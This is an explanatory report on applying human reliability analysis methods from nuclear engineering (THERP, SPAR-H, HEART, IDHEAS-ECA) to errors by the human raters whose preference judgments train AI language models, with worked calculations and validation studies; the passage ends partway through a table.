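# Modeling Rater Error in Human Feedback with Human Reliability Analysis

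## How human ratings are used in AI, and what counts as an error

Companies that build AI language models train and test them partly on human judgments. The people who make these judgments, called raters, might read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Raters sometimes choose wrongly when they are tired, skim the answers, or believe a false statement because it is fluently written, and these mistakes can end up in the training data.

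Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries use a family of methods called human reliability analysis (HRA) to estimate how likely a person is to make an error in a defined task under defined conditions, such as fatigue, time pressure or a badly laid-out screen. No published study appears to have applied HRA to the human ratings used to develop AI models. Whether it could work there depends first on what the ratings are for and what counts as an error.

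### From a comparison to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing, and it tends to reproduce what that writing contains, including harmful material. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, raters rank possible outputs. Second, if several people have ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the results to train a second model, the reward model, to score any output. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to train the language model, making it more likely to produce outputs that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings, but they still need people to rank outputs.

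Raters usually make preference comparisons, in which they say which of two outputs is better. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale and then kept only which output won. Lambert also points out that the winning answer need not be correct. If both answers are wrong, a rater who picks the less wrong one has still done the job properly.

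A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects these choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would pick A. Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of 3 predicts about 95 in 100. Training compares each prediction with a recorded choice and applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. After a choice of B, the next adjustment narrows the gap between the scores.

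Now suppose that 100 raters see the pair and 73 pick A. The other 27 may have preferred B's tone, clicked the wrong button, or believed something false in B. The formula represents all of these reasons with one number, the gap, and the best-fitting gap is about 1 whichever reasons applied.

### What people still rate

Human raters no longer supply all of the feedback. A computer can run code or check the answer to a mathematics problem, and Lambert describes how developers use such checks to build comparisons without a rater, marking the correct answer as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. AI models also rate answers, sometimes by applying written principles that people have chosen. Coyne notes that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, and that initial studies found it about as good or better on benchmarks. AI models now grade answers in testing too. When Anthropic (2026)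 checked its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model for political even-handedness, using 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints, another Claude model graded the answers.

Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

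Companies still use human feedback on a large scale. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists its crowd workers' jobs as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behavior). Roughly 50,000 people used the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That figure counts conversational exchanges, and the number of ratings is unpublished. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

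Much of this money pays for professional judgment. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers to teach and grade models. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the trade, explains that companies pay professionals to write the tests because no automatic test can measure whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. It follows Katya (a pseudonym), a contractor whose first project had several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. An error in such a list could do more damage than a wrong click, because it would recur whenever the list was used to grade an answer.

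Katya's second project was closer to ordinary rating. She judged real conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions. The introductory call came 45 minutes after the contract, at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, and Katya then worked until she had to sleep. A reliability analyst would want to know the task, the short notice, the hour, and how long she worked.

### Wrong by whose standard?

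Some ratings have a right answer. If a task asks for accuracy, a rater who prefers the answer with the wrong medication dose has made an error. Other ratings have no right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace. One model answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Raters who disagree over that pair are expressing different preferences about length.

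Many cases fall between these, and for them the standard depends on what the developer wants raters for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to look at. They may supply *evidence* about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold *authority*, as a representative sample of the public whose decision counts because of who they are. Coyne writes about how developers should select, instruct and check raters, but each role also implies a definition of error.

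| Role of the rater | Example | What an error is | Does disagreement between raters signal error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | A choice that the developer would not have made | Yes; answers marked in advance by the developer are another check |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | A choice that conflicts with the fact | Often, though raters can also agree on something false |
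| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A misreport of what the community thinks, or of the rater's own view if the rater is there as one member of a sample | No, because communities are divided |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a disputed political question? | A failure to record one's own decision, or an answer to some other question | No |

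The same rating can therefore be an error in one project and valid in another. Suppose a rater prefers a jokey reply to a serious one. If the rater's job is to apply the company's preferences and the company wants serious replies, the choice is an error and the company may overrule it. If the rater sits on a panel with authority over tone, nobody can overrule the choice.

Developers have made different choices here, and rarely spelled them out. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In its own 2022 project, Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads the first as extension and the second as evidence, but thinks neither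 is a pure case. OpenAI also instructed raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinions. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why agreement between raters is so often low. If so, unclear instructions cause some of what looks like rater error.

### How much disagreement is error?

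Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets that kept every rater's judgment. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers and four raters for each pair, raters disagreed over which answer was better in 39% of pairs, excluding cases of only slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters for each, they disagreed in 24%. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

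The team read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length came up in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, vague prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%. The errors category covers faults in the model's answers: invented facts, broken output, or a confident reply that names the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a way of finding prime numbers, when the user had asked for something else. Only the raters who missed such a fault clearly erred, since others saw it but thought it minor. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes the same figures to mean that pure rater error explains fewer than a quarter of the disputes.

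That is good evidence against treating every minority vote as noise. It is much weaker evidence that raters seldom err, because the team examined only pairs that raters disagreed on. When all four raters believe the same false claim, the pair is recorded as unanimous and is left out of the analysis.

The reason behind a rating is a more useful test of error than disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* counts a label as an error when the rater gave it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a fault in the interface, and treats the remaining variation as legitimate. Experts often disagree legitimately. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health chatbots, expert raters disagreed because they had different frameworks for what a good response is, and more careful reading would not have resolved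 their disagreement. This test is hard to apply because datasets seldom record raters' reasons, so developers use cruder rules. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discarded logically inconsistent labels but kept cases where raters put the same answer first and differed only over whether the other was "normal" or "bad".

Some responses fit neither heading. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a non-attitude from survey research. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but must choose an option. A rater who must score a routine greeting may give such an answer. The score is hard to call an error because there is nothing for it to be wrong about, but in the data it looks the same as any other score.

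### Slips, mistakes and errors that lean

Where a right answer does exist, raters can miss it through slips or mistakes, which psychologists treat as different kinds of error. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to people who label social media posts during natural disasters. A mistake comes from wrong or missing knowledge, as when a labeler has not yet seen enough posts about infrastructure damage to know what belongs in that category. A slip occurs when the labeler knows the right category but chooses another, as when "donations" comes to mind first after a long run of posts about donations and the labeler applies it to a post about a collapsed bridge.

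In a preference comparison, a rater makes a mistake by preferring a piece of code without knowing that it will crash, and a slip by spotting the bug in the left-hand answer but accidentally clicking "left". Both errors are recorded as the same wrong choice, but they need different remedies. Pandey and colleagues recommend more and better-chosen examples to reduce mistakes. They expect such training to do little against slips, for which they propose changing the order of items so that no category dominates. For errors caused by haste and workload, they suggest reminders and a cap on items per hour. Lambert's account of commercial data collection contains a hint of the first kind of error. In a typical six-week contract, buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, while raters get used to the task and buyers fix their own instructions.

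A second distinction is between random error, which favors no particular kind of answer, and systematic error, which leans in a predictable direction. When many ratings are combined, majority voting reduces random error but can amplify systematic error. If five raters judge a pair with a knowable right answer, and each independently has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But if the wrong answer is so fluent that each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time, and adding more raters increases that percentage.

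The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among raters' known biases a preference for longer answers and for confident but wrong ones, along with standards that drift over time. Lambert adds that the opening of an answer can sway raters disproportionately, and that they reward flattery. The distinction between slips and mistakes does not quite match the one between random and systematic errors. For example, the labeler with "donations" in mind slips in a direction that anyone who knew the order of the posts could have predicted.

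Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions under which disagreement is mostly random error and pooling ratings recovers the truth. Raters must share an understanding of what they are judging, their views must be stable, and the interface must capture those views without distortion. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one plausibly meet all three. The question "Which is more helpful?" can fail the first condition, because one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and another practical. Each rater may be consistent, so asking them twice would not reveal that they interpret the question differently.

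### When the model knows more than the rater

Systematic error matters most where raters lack the expertise to judge an output well. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), focuses on this case. It assumes that the model has more expertise than its raters, and that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. For example, a rater may have to judge code without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run. Limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots can then push the training signal in the wrong direction. In Coyne's terms, the agenda deals only with evidence about facts, so it excludes disputes over which standard to use and leaves the problem of how to meet that standard.

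Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. These methods generally turn a hard judgment into easier ones that people can be trusted to make. For example, an AI assistant might help the rater, or two strong models might argue opposite sides while a human judge decides which one won.

In its agenda, the institute poses several testable questions about raters. Would it help to give more weight to choices that a rater feels sure of, or to raters whose confidence tends to match their accuracy? Does pooling several people's answers improve the result, and does it matter whether they talk first? The institute also asks whether the benefit of longer thought justifies collecting less data, and whether raters can learn which choices deserve more time. Very easy choices deserve little time, but so do very hard ones that more thought will not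 settle. The institute is also concerned that raters may ignore a helpful AI out of overconfidence or follow it uncritically when it is wrong. Finally, it asks whether people who can question the strong model get better at telling when its answers are accurate, and which questions work.

Human reliability analysis can help analyze such problems by dividing a task into steps and estimating how much conditions like haste, fatigue or a confusing screen raise the chance that each step fails. It needs a defined correct action to count failures against, so it is far more useful when a rater is checking a dose than when a rater is choosing between a long and a short answer about necklaces.

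## How human reliability analysis calculates the chance of an error

In the 1960s, Alan Swain, a psychologist at Sandia Laboratories, began estimating how often workers made mistakes while assembling nuclear weapons. That work became the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the first widely used method of human reliability analysis. Parts of THERP appeared in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government estimate of the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants, and the complete handbook followed in 1983.

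The Reactor Safety Study was a probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers trace the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and multiply the probabilities along each chain. In an invented example, a plant loses the water supply to its steam generators once in ten years, the backup pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the operators then fail to cool the reactor some other way one time in 50. That chain damages the reactor about once in five million years. Records of past breakdowns can supply the first two figures. The third is a human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person or crew fails a defined task on one attempt. If the HEP is three times too low, the estimate for the whole chain is too low by the same factor.

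An analyst using THERP breaks the task into small steps and looks up each one in the handbook's tables. The entries are very specific. For instance, an operator who glances at a digital display to check it has a 0.001 chance of misreading it. The analyst then adjusts for conditions such as stress, accounts for how one error can make the next more likely, and combines the steps in a branching diagram. Boring and Blackman (2007) note in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* that using THERP took considerable training, and that methods built on lists of example tasks were prone to mismatches when an analyst had to match a new task to one on the list. Later methods use a few broad kinds of task and put most of the detail into performance-shaping factors (PSFs), the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error.

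### SPAR-H: two starting points and eight multipliers

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) dates from 1995 and took its present form in 2005. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a quicker alternative to THERP. The NRC has since added step-by-step guidance for its own risk analysts on using the worksheets.

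The analyst first splits the task into diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and action (doing it). Each part has a nominal human error probability (HEP), which is the probability of an error before adjusting for conditions. It is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (which includes the interface), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and the analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by all eight to get the estimate.

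These are the 2005 manual's diagnosis multipliers for the five factors that carry over most easily to other kinds of work:

| Factor | Worse than normal | Normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate: 10 | 1 | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2 | 1 | none |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2 | 1 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
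| Ergonomics and interface | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10 | 1 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: 5 | 1 | none |

The multipliers for actions are nearly the same, but the analyst measures time differently and applies the 0.1 multiplier only when people have at least five times as long as they need.

To see how the calculation works, suppose a nuclear reactor has lost the water supply to its steam generators, which normally carry its heat away. The control-room crew has to recognize this and start an emergency procedure called feed and bleed, which pumps cold water into the reactor and lets hot water out through relief valves. The procedure spills radioactive water inside the containment building, so the crew has a reason to put it off.

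An analyst might rate stress as high, the diagnosis as moderately complex, and every other factor as normal. The HEP for diagnosis is then 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04. Only stress affects the action, so its HEP is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Adding the two gives 0.042, or about one failure in 24.

Simple multiplication breaks down when several conditions are bad. With barely adequate time, extreme stress and a poor interface, the multipliers come to 10 × 5 × 10 = 500, and the HEP for diagnosis would be 5, which is impossible for a probability. The manual therefore has a correction for cases where three or more factors are negative, meaning that their multipliers are above 1:

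HEP = N·C / (N·(C − 1) + 1)

Here N is the nominal HEP and C is the product of the multipliers. For the impossible case, the formula gives 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83.

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure by C instead of multiplying the probability. Odds have no upper limit, so the probability stays below 1 however large C gets. Suppose the crew in the example also has a poor interface for its diagnosis, so that C is now 2 × 2 × 10 = 40. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 40 makes them 40 to 99. That is a probability of 40/139, or 0.29, whereas multiplying the probability itself would have given 0.4.

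The correction starts only at the third negative factor, so adding that factor can lower the estimated chance of error. An analyst who finds barely adequate time and a poor interface, and nothing else wrong, multiplies 0.01 by 100 and gets 1, or certain failure. If the same crew is also under high stress, the correction applies and the estimate falls to 0.67. This drop comes only from the switch in formulas, and an analyst comparing two versions of a workplace would have to watch for it.

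### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman traced SPAR-H's numbers to their sources. The nominal HEP for diagnosis is a THERP figure for a control-room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The nominal HEP for action matches the Reactor Safety Study's figure for operating a switch wrongly after making the right decision. Several THERP tasks also have this action value, including picking the wrong display from a group that look alike.

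SPAR-H's multipliers for available time have the clearest origin. In THERP's table, the chance that a crew has failed to diagnose the event drops from 0.1 after 20 minutes to 0.01 after 30 minutes, 0.001 after an hour and 0.0001 after a day. Dividing each figure by 0.01 gives the SPAR-H multipliers of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

Other SPAR-H multipliers follow THERP less closely. THERP indicates that people checking a task do about twice as badly without written procedures, but the 1995 version of SPAR-H multiplied the chance of error by 10 when procedures were absent, and the 2005 version multiplies it by 50. Some multipliers had no THERP source. For fitness for duty, the developers found little evidence to separate one degree of impairment from another, so they chose a deliberately pessimistic 25. For poor crew dynamics, they reasoned that a badly coordinated crew would perform about as well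 as an untrained one or one without procedures, so they used 10. In 1999 they also began lowering the chance of error for conditions that are better than normal. They could use THERP's table for extra time, but they had no data for the other benefits and relied on expert judgment.

SPAR-H's number for tiredness is less trustworthy than its number for time, because it began as a cautious guess and the number for time came from a table. The number for time may still not suit other kinds of work, since the table describes trained crews diagnosing reactor faults over minutes and hours.

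The manual also warns that the effects of different conditions may not multiply in real life, and that the factors may overlap. Stress and available time could easily overlap. In 1995 stress, complexity and workload formed a single factor, with the time available built into its levels, and the 1999 revision split it into three. A crew that is short of time will usually be stressed as well, so an analyst who rates both as poor may be counting one problem twice.

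### HEART: how much of each condition is present?

Jerry Williams, a British ergonomist, published the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the mid-1980s. SPAR-H has two nominal HEPs, while HEART has one for each of its generic task types, and the analyst picks the type that best fits the job. The nominal HEP is 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed, 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, and 0.09 for a fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention. It falls to 0.02 for a routine, highly practised task and 0.0004 for a completely familiar and well-designed one.

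Next, the analyst goes through a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each has a maximum effect, which is the most it could multiply the chance of an error. The largest is 17, for unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation. Others include 11 for a shortage of time to notice and correct errors, 6 for information overload, 5 for unclear performance standards, 4 for poor feedback from the system, and 3 for inexperience.

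Conditions are seldom as bad as they could possibly be, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

HEP = N × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

N is the nominal HEP for the task type, E is a condition's maximum effect, and A is the proportion of that effect that applies. The bracketed term equals 1 when A is 0, so the condition doesn't change the HEP, and it equals E when A is 1.

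An analyst might classify the task of the crew with the failing reactor as changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking, which has a nominal HEP of 0.003. If the shortage of time is a fifth as bad as it could be, it multiplies the HEP by 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3. If poor feedback from the instruments is half as bad as it could be, it multiplies the HEP by 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The estimated HEP is then 0.003 × 3 × 2.5 = 0.0225.

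The brackets also show which problem to fix first, hence the "reduction" in HEART's name. Removing the time shortage would cut the estimate to 0.0075, while fixing the instruments would cut it only to 0.009.

This estimate depends on the choice of task type. A second analyst could reasonably call feed and bleed a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill. With the same two conditions, that analyst would get 0.16 × 7.5 = 1.2 and have to cap it at 1. That is more than 40 times the first analyst's estimate, even though the two disagree only about which task description fits best.

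HEART and SPAR-H also disagree sharply about how much tiredness raises the chance of error. HEART's maximum multiplier for disrupted sleep is 1.1. For long spells of repetitive, undemanding work, it is 1.1 for the first half hour and a further 1.05 for each hour after that. SPAR-H's multiplier for degraded fitness, which can include fatigue, is 5. The two methods define these conditions differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

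### IDHEAS-ECA: which mental step fails?

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, describes a newer and more detailed method. It has five "macrocognitive functions", or broad kinds of mental work:

- detection, which is noticing cues or gathering information
- understanding, which is making sense of that information
- decisionmaking, which includes weighing options and making judgments
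- action execution, which is carrying out the decision
- interteam coordination, which covers work between separate teams

A failure of any one of these functions is called a cognitive failure mode. An operator who never notices an alarm fails at detection. One who notices it but blames the wrong pump fails at understanding, and one who knows the cause but delays fixing it fails at decisionmaking. The analyst counts only the functions the task needs and judges each one assuming the earlier ones succeeded, so that a missed alarm isn't also counted as a failure to understand it.

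Before calculating anything, the analyst writes an account of the event with a timeline and identifies the critical tasks, which are the ones whose failure would make the whole action fail. The NRC warns that analysts who skip this stage may pick the wrong failure modes and conditions, or count the same difficulty twice.

The conditions fall under 20 performance-influencing factors, the NRC's newer term for PSFs. Three base factors set the starting probability of each failure mode: how familiar the situation is, whether the information is available and reliable, and how complex the task is. The other 17 modify that probability, and include the interface, training, procedures, interruptions, mental fatigue, and time pressure and stress.

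The table below lists some of the values for task complexity. The first column of figures gives the lowest probability the method allows, which applies when none of the three base factors causes any difficulty.

| Function | Lowest value | A moderate difficulty | A severe difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.0001 | 0.003: following a few competing signals (fewer than 7) | 0.1: no alarm or rule prompts the search |
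| Understanding | 0.001 | 0.02: combining two relations between things | 0.3: combining more than four |
| Decisionmaking | 0.001 | 0.012: choosing among several strategies | 0.14: goals that conflict |
| Action execution | 0.0001 | 0.001: many straightforward steps | 0.1: breaking a trained habit |
| Interteam coordination | 0.001 | 0.01: moderately complex messages | 0.1: extremely complex messages |

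Vague criteria have entries too. The value is 0.01 when people have to detect something by an ambiguous standard that needs subjective judgment, or when the criteria for a decision are ambiguous or hard to assess.

The other two base factors can matter as much. For both understanding and decisionmaking, an unfamiliar and rarely performed task has a value of 0.1. A bias toward the wrong strategy, or a mistaken mental picture of the situation, has a value of 0.026. Information missing a small but important part has a value of 0.05, and misleading or inaccurate information has a value of 0.3. This makes misleading information one of the worst conditions in the tables, about as bad as an event so rare that nobody has a plan for it.

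When more than one base factor causes difficulty, the analyst combines them as separate chances to fail:

P(base) = 1 − (1 − P(information)) × (1 − P(familiarity)) × (1 − P(complexity))

The same rule gives the chance that at least one of a task's failure modes occurs, and then the chance that at least one of an action's critical tasks fails.

Crews train for feed and bleed but rarely do it for real, which gives error probabilities of 0.001 for detection and action and 0.01 for understanding and decisionmaking. The procedure has many straightforward steps, which raises the probability for action to about 0.002. If nothing else makes an error more likely, the chance that at least one of the four fails is 1 − (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.998), or about 0.023.

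Now suppose that the crew hesitates to release radioactive water. The NRC treats hesitation over feed and bleed as a case of conflicting goals, with a value of 0.14. The chance of failure in decisionmaking rises from 0.01 to 0.149, and the chance for the whole task from 0.023 to 0.16. Better alarms would do almost nothing to reduce this risk because most of it now comes from the decision itself. A plant could respond with a firmer rule about when to start feed and bleed. SPAR-H has a single category for diagnosis, so it would not have distinguished a crew that does not understand the problem from one that understands it and waits.

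### Adding effects or multiplying them

Each of the 17 modifying factors has a weight for each failure mode. The weight is the error rate when the factor is present divided by the error rate when it is absent. If people misread 2% of the gauges on a clear panel and 3% on a cluttered one, clutter has a weight of 1.5.

SPAR-H and HEART follow a multiplicative rule, in which every condition multiplies the effect of the others. In IDHEAS-ECA the modifying factors follow an additive rule, in which the analyst adds up how far each weight exceeds 1:

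P(failure mode) = P(base) × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

R is a recovery factor, which accounts for errors that people catch in time. It is 1 unless the analyst has a reason to change it.

The choice of rule matters more as the number of conditions grows. Two conditions that each double the error rate quadruple it under the multiplicative rule and triple it under the additive one. Four conditions with weights of 5 multiply it by 625 under the multiplicative rule and by 17 under the additive one. IDHEAS-ECA is therefore much less likely than SPAR-H to produce a probability above 1, and has less need of a correction.

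The two rules also differ on whether one condition changes the effect of another. Suppose that fresh, unhurried workers make errors 2% of the time, that fatigue doubles the rate, and that hurry triples it. Under the additive rule, fatigue adds two percentage points whether or not workers are hurried, so tired, hurried workers err 8% of the time. Under the multiplicative rule, fatigue adds two points for unhurried workers but six for hurried ones, who then err 12% of the time. An experiment would have to vary both conditions together to tell the rules apart, because studies that vary one at a time fit either rule.

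The NRC presents the additive rule as an approximation. It says that adding the weights does not always give a good estimate of the combined effect of related factors, and it lists interactions between factors as future work.

Good conditions cancel a penalty instead of having weights below 1. For example, the analyst can stop treating an event as unfamiliar if people have had training specific to it. Discomfort, such as from a hot, humid room, affects the estimate only if it is bad enough for people to make more errors.

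### Running out of time and feeling rushed

A crew can do everything correctly and still finish too late. IDHEAS-ECA has a separate probability for this, Pt, the chance that the time the action requires is longer than the time available. The failures described so far make up Pc, which assumes that there is enough time. The analyst combines the two like this:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Both lengths of time can vary. The time available depends on things like how fast the water level in a tank falls, which engineers can calculate within a range. The time required varies from crew to crew. Analysts estimate it from simulator exercises and interviews with operators, and they have to allow for a few crews being far slower than the rest. They then describe both times as probability distributions and calculate how often the time available would be shorter than the time required.

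In the NRC's example, half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and is under 35 minutes in 95% of cases. If both times follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values, Pt is 0.0029. Shortening the median time available from 30 minutes to 24, with the same relative spread, would raise Pt to about 0.10, even though the crew would be no more careless.

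Pt depends heavily on the shape of the curves. Replacing the lognormal curve for the time available with another common one, a Weibull curve with the same median and 95% point, raises Pt almost ninefold, to 0.025. Treating the time available as exactly 30 minutes instead lowers Pt to 0.00013, and the NRC cautions that using a fixed time leads to underestimates. For the crew that does not hesitate, whose Pc is 0.023, the overall HEP is 0.026 with the lognormal curve and 0.047 with the Weibull curve.

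Feeling rushed counts toward Pc. Pt is based on people working at a normal pace, while the time-pressure factor in Pc covers their sense of urgency, which may not match the time they have. Operators with an hour to spare can misjudge the situation, hurry, and misread a gauge, so they have a higher Pc and almost no Pt. Others may work calmly and carefully because they don't know they have only five minutes left, so they have a lower Pc and a higher Pt. More time would help the calm operators, but it would help the hurried ones only if they knew they had it.

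SPAR-H's factor for available time does not distinguish the risk that the crew will finish late from the risk that it will make a mistake by hurrying. A rating of barely adequate time multiplies the human error probability (HEP) by 10 in both cases.

### Caught errors and missing data

Some errors do no harm because someone notices and corrects them in time. To account for this, an analyst using IDHEAS-ECA can raise the recovery factor R above 1. An R of 2, for example, halves the probability of a failure mode. The NRC requires that people can go back and correct the failed step, that something reveals the error, that someone is responsible for watching for it, and that enough time remains to correct it. The NRC gives no standard values for R. For an earlier version of the method, which covered trained control-room crews following familiar procedures, experts estimated recovery factors from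 2 to 20.

Analysts can easily give too much credit for recovery, because the basic error probabilities already account for some of it. Much of the data behind them describes people who check their own work or have a colleague check it. The lowest values in the tables are meant to be the best that a supervised team with such checks can achieve. The estimate for a person who works alone and unchecked should probably start higher.

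The NRC's staff derived the probabilities and weights from error data gathered by July 2019. They trusted systematically collected records from nuclear plants most, and laboratory experiments with students least. Where the results of a few studies differed, they combined them into a range and took the middle. Tests on crews are needed to determine how well the resulting estimates match the errors crews actually make.

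For many conditions, the staff had no usable error rates. If the literature showed only qualitatively that a condition harmed performance, they gave it a weight of 1.1. If researchers had measured the harm in a form that did not convert into error rates, the staff gave it 1.2. The true effect could be smaller or much larger. A weight of 1.1 may therefore look like evidence that a condition hardly matters, even though nobody has measured the size of its effect.

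## How well these methods predict the errors of trained operators

Researchers test an HRA method by comparing its estimates with how often people actually fail. This is hard for nuclear plants because trained crews seldom fail and no plant can spare its operators for thousands of simulator runs. Researchers have therefore used tasks with good error records, or simulated accidents so difficult that many crews fail.

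### Estimates within a factor of ten

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues took the first approach. They tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quicker method from the British nuclear fuel industry, on tasks whose error probabilities they already knew. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, which applies HEART to drug labels, summarizes the results. Taken together, the estimates correlated significantly with the true values, and 23 individual correlations were also significant. Precision ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72%. HEART's highest precision was about 77%.

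An estimate counted as precise if it came within a factor of ten of the true value. For a task that people fail 2% of the time, any estimate from 0.2% to 20% would count. More than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten. This precision may be good enough for an engineer who has to tell a risk of one in 10,000 from a risk of one in ten, but it would be much less useful for determining whether raters choose wrongly 5% or 20% of the time.

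### Fourteen crews in a Norwegian simulator

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared predictions made with these methods to the performance of licensed operators. Fourteen crews responded to simulated accidents in a full-scale copy of a control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts tried to predict how the crews would perform, using methods that included HEART, SPAR-H and several descendants of THERP. The crews did not know which accidents to expect, and the staff who analyzed their performance had not seen the predictions.

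The crews faced two kinds of accident. In one, a tube bursts inside a steam generator and radioactive water leaks out of the reactor's cooling loop. In the other, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew has to start feed and bleed. Each accident had a basic and a complex version, and the four versions gave the analysts 15 tasks to assess.

The same crews doing the same job failed far more often under worse conditions, which supports the central idea of HRA. In the basic version of the burst-tube scenario, all 14 crews found and isolated the damaged steam generator. When the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak also failed, seven of the 14 failed to do so. In the loss-of-water scenario, simulator problems left usable results from only ten crews. All ten started feed and bleed in time in the basic version, but seven did not when two of the three water-level readings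 were wrong.

The analysts were less successful at quantifying the difference. Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the remaining estimates for the burst tube typically differed by a factor of 100. For the loss of water, they differed by a factor of ten or slightly more. A later summary, *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, gives the spread as nearly a factor of 1,000.

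Many teams also underestimated the hardest tasks. One team used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP whose developer expected it to err on the side of caution. These are four of its estimates:

| Task | Estimated chance of failure | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly after a burst tube, basic version | 0.004 | 1 of 14 |
| The same task, complex version | 0.025 | 2 of 14 |
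| The hardest task after a burst tube | 0.025 | All |
| Start feed and bleed before the reactor is damaged, after missing the first chance | 0.312 | 0 of 7 |

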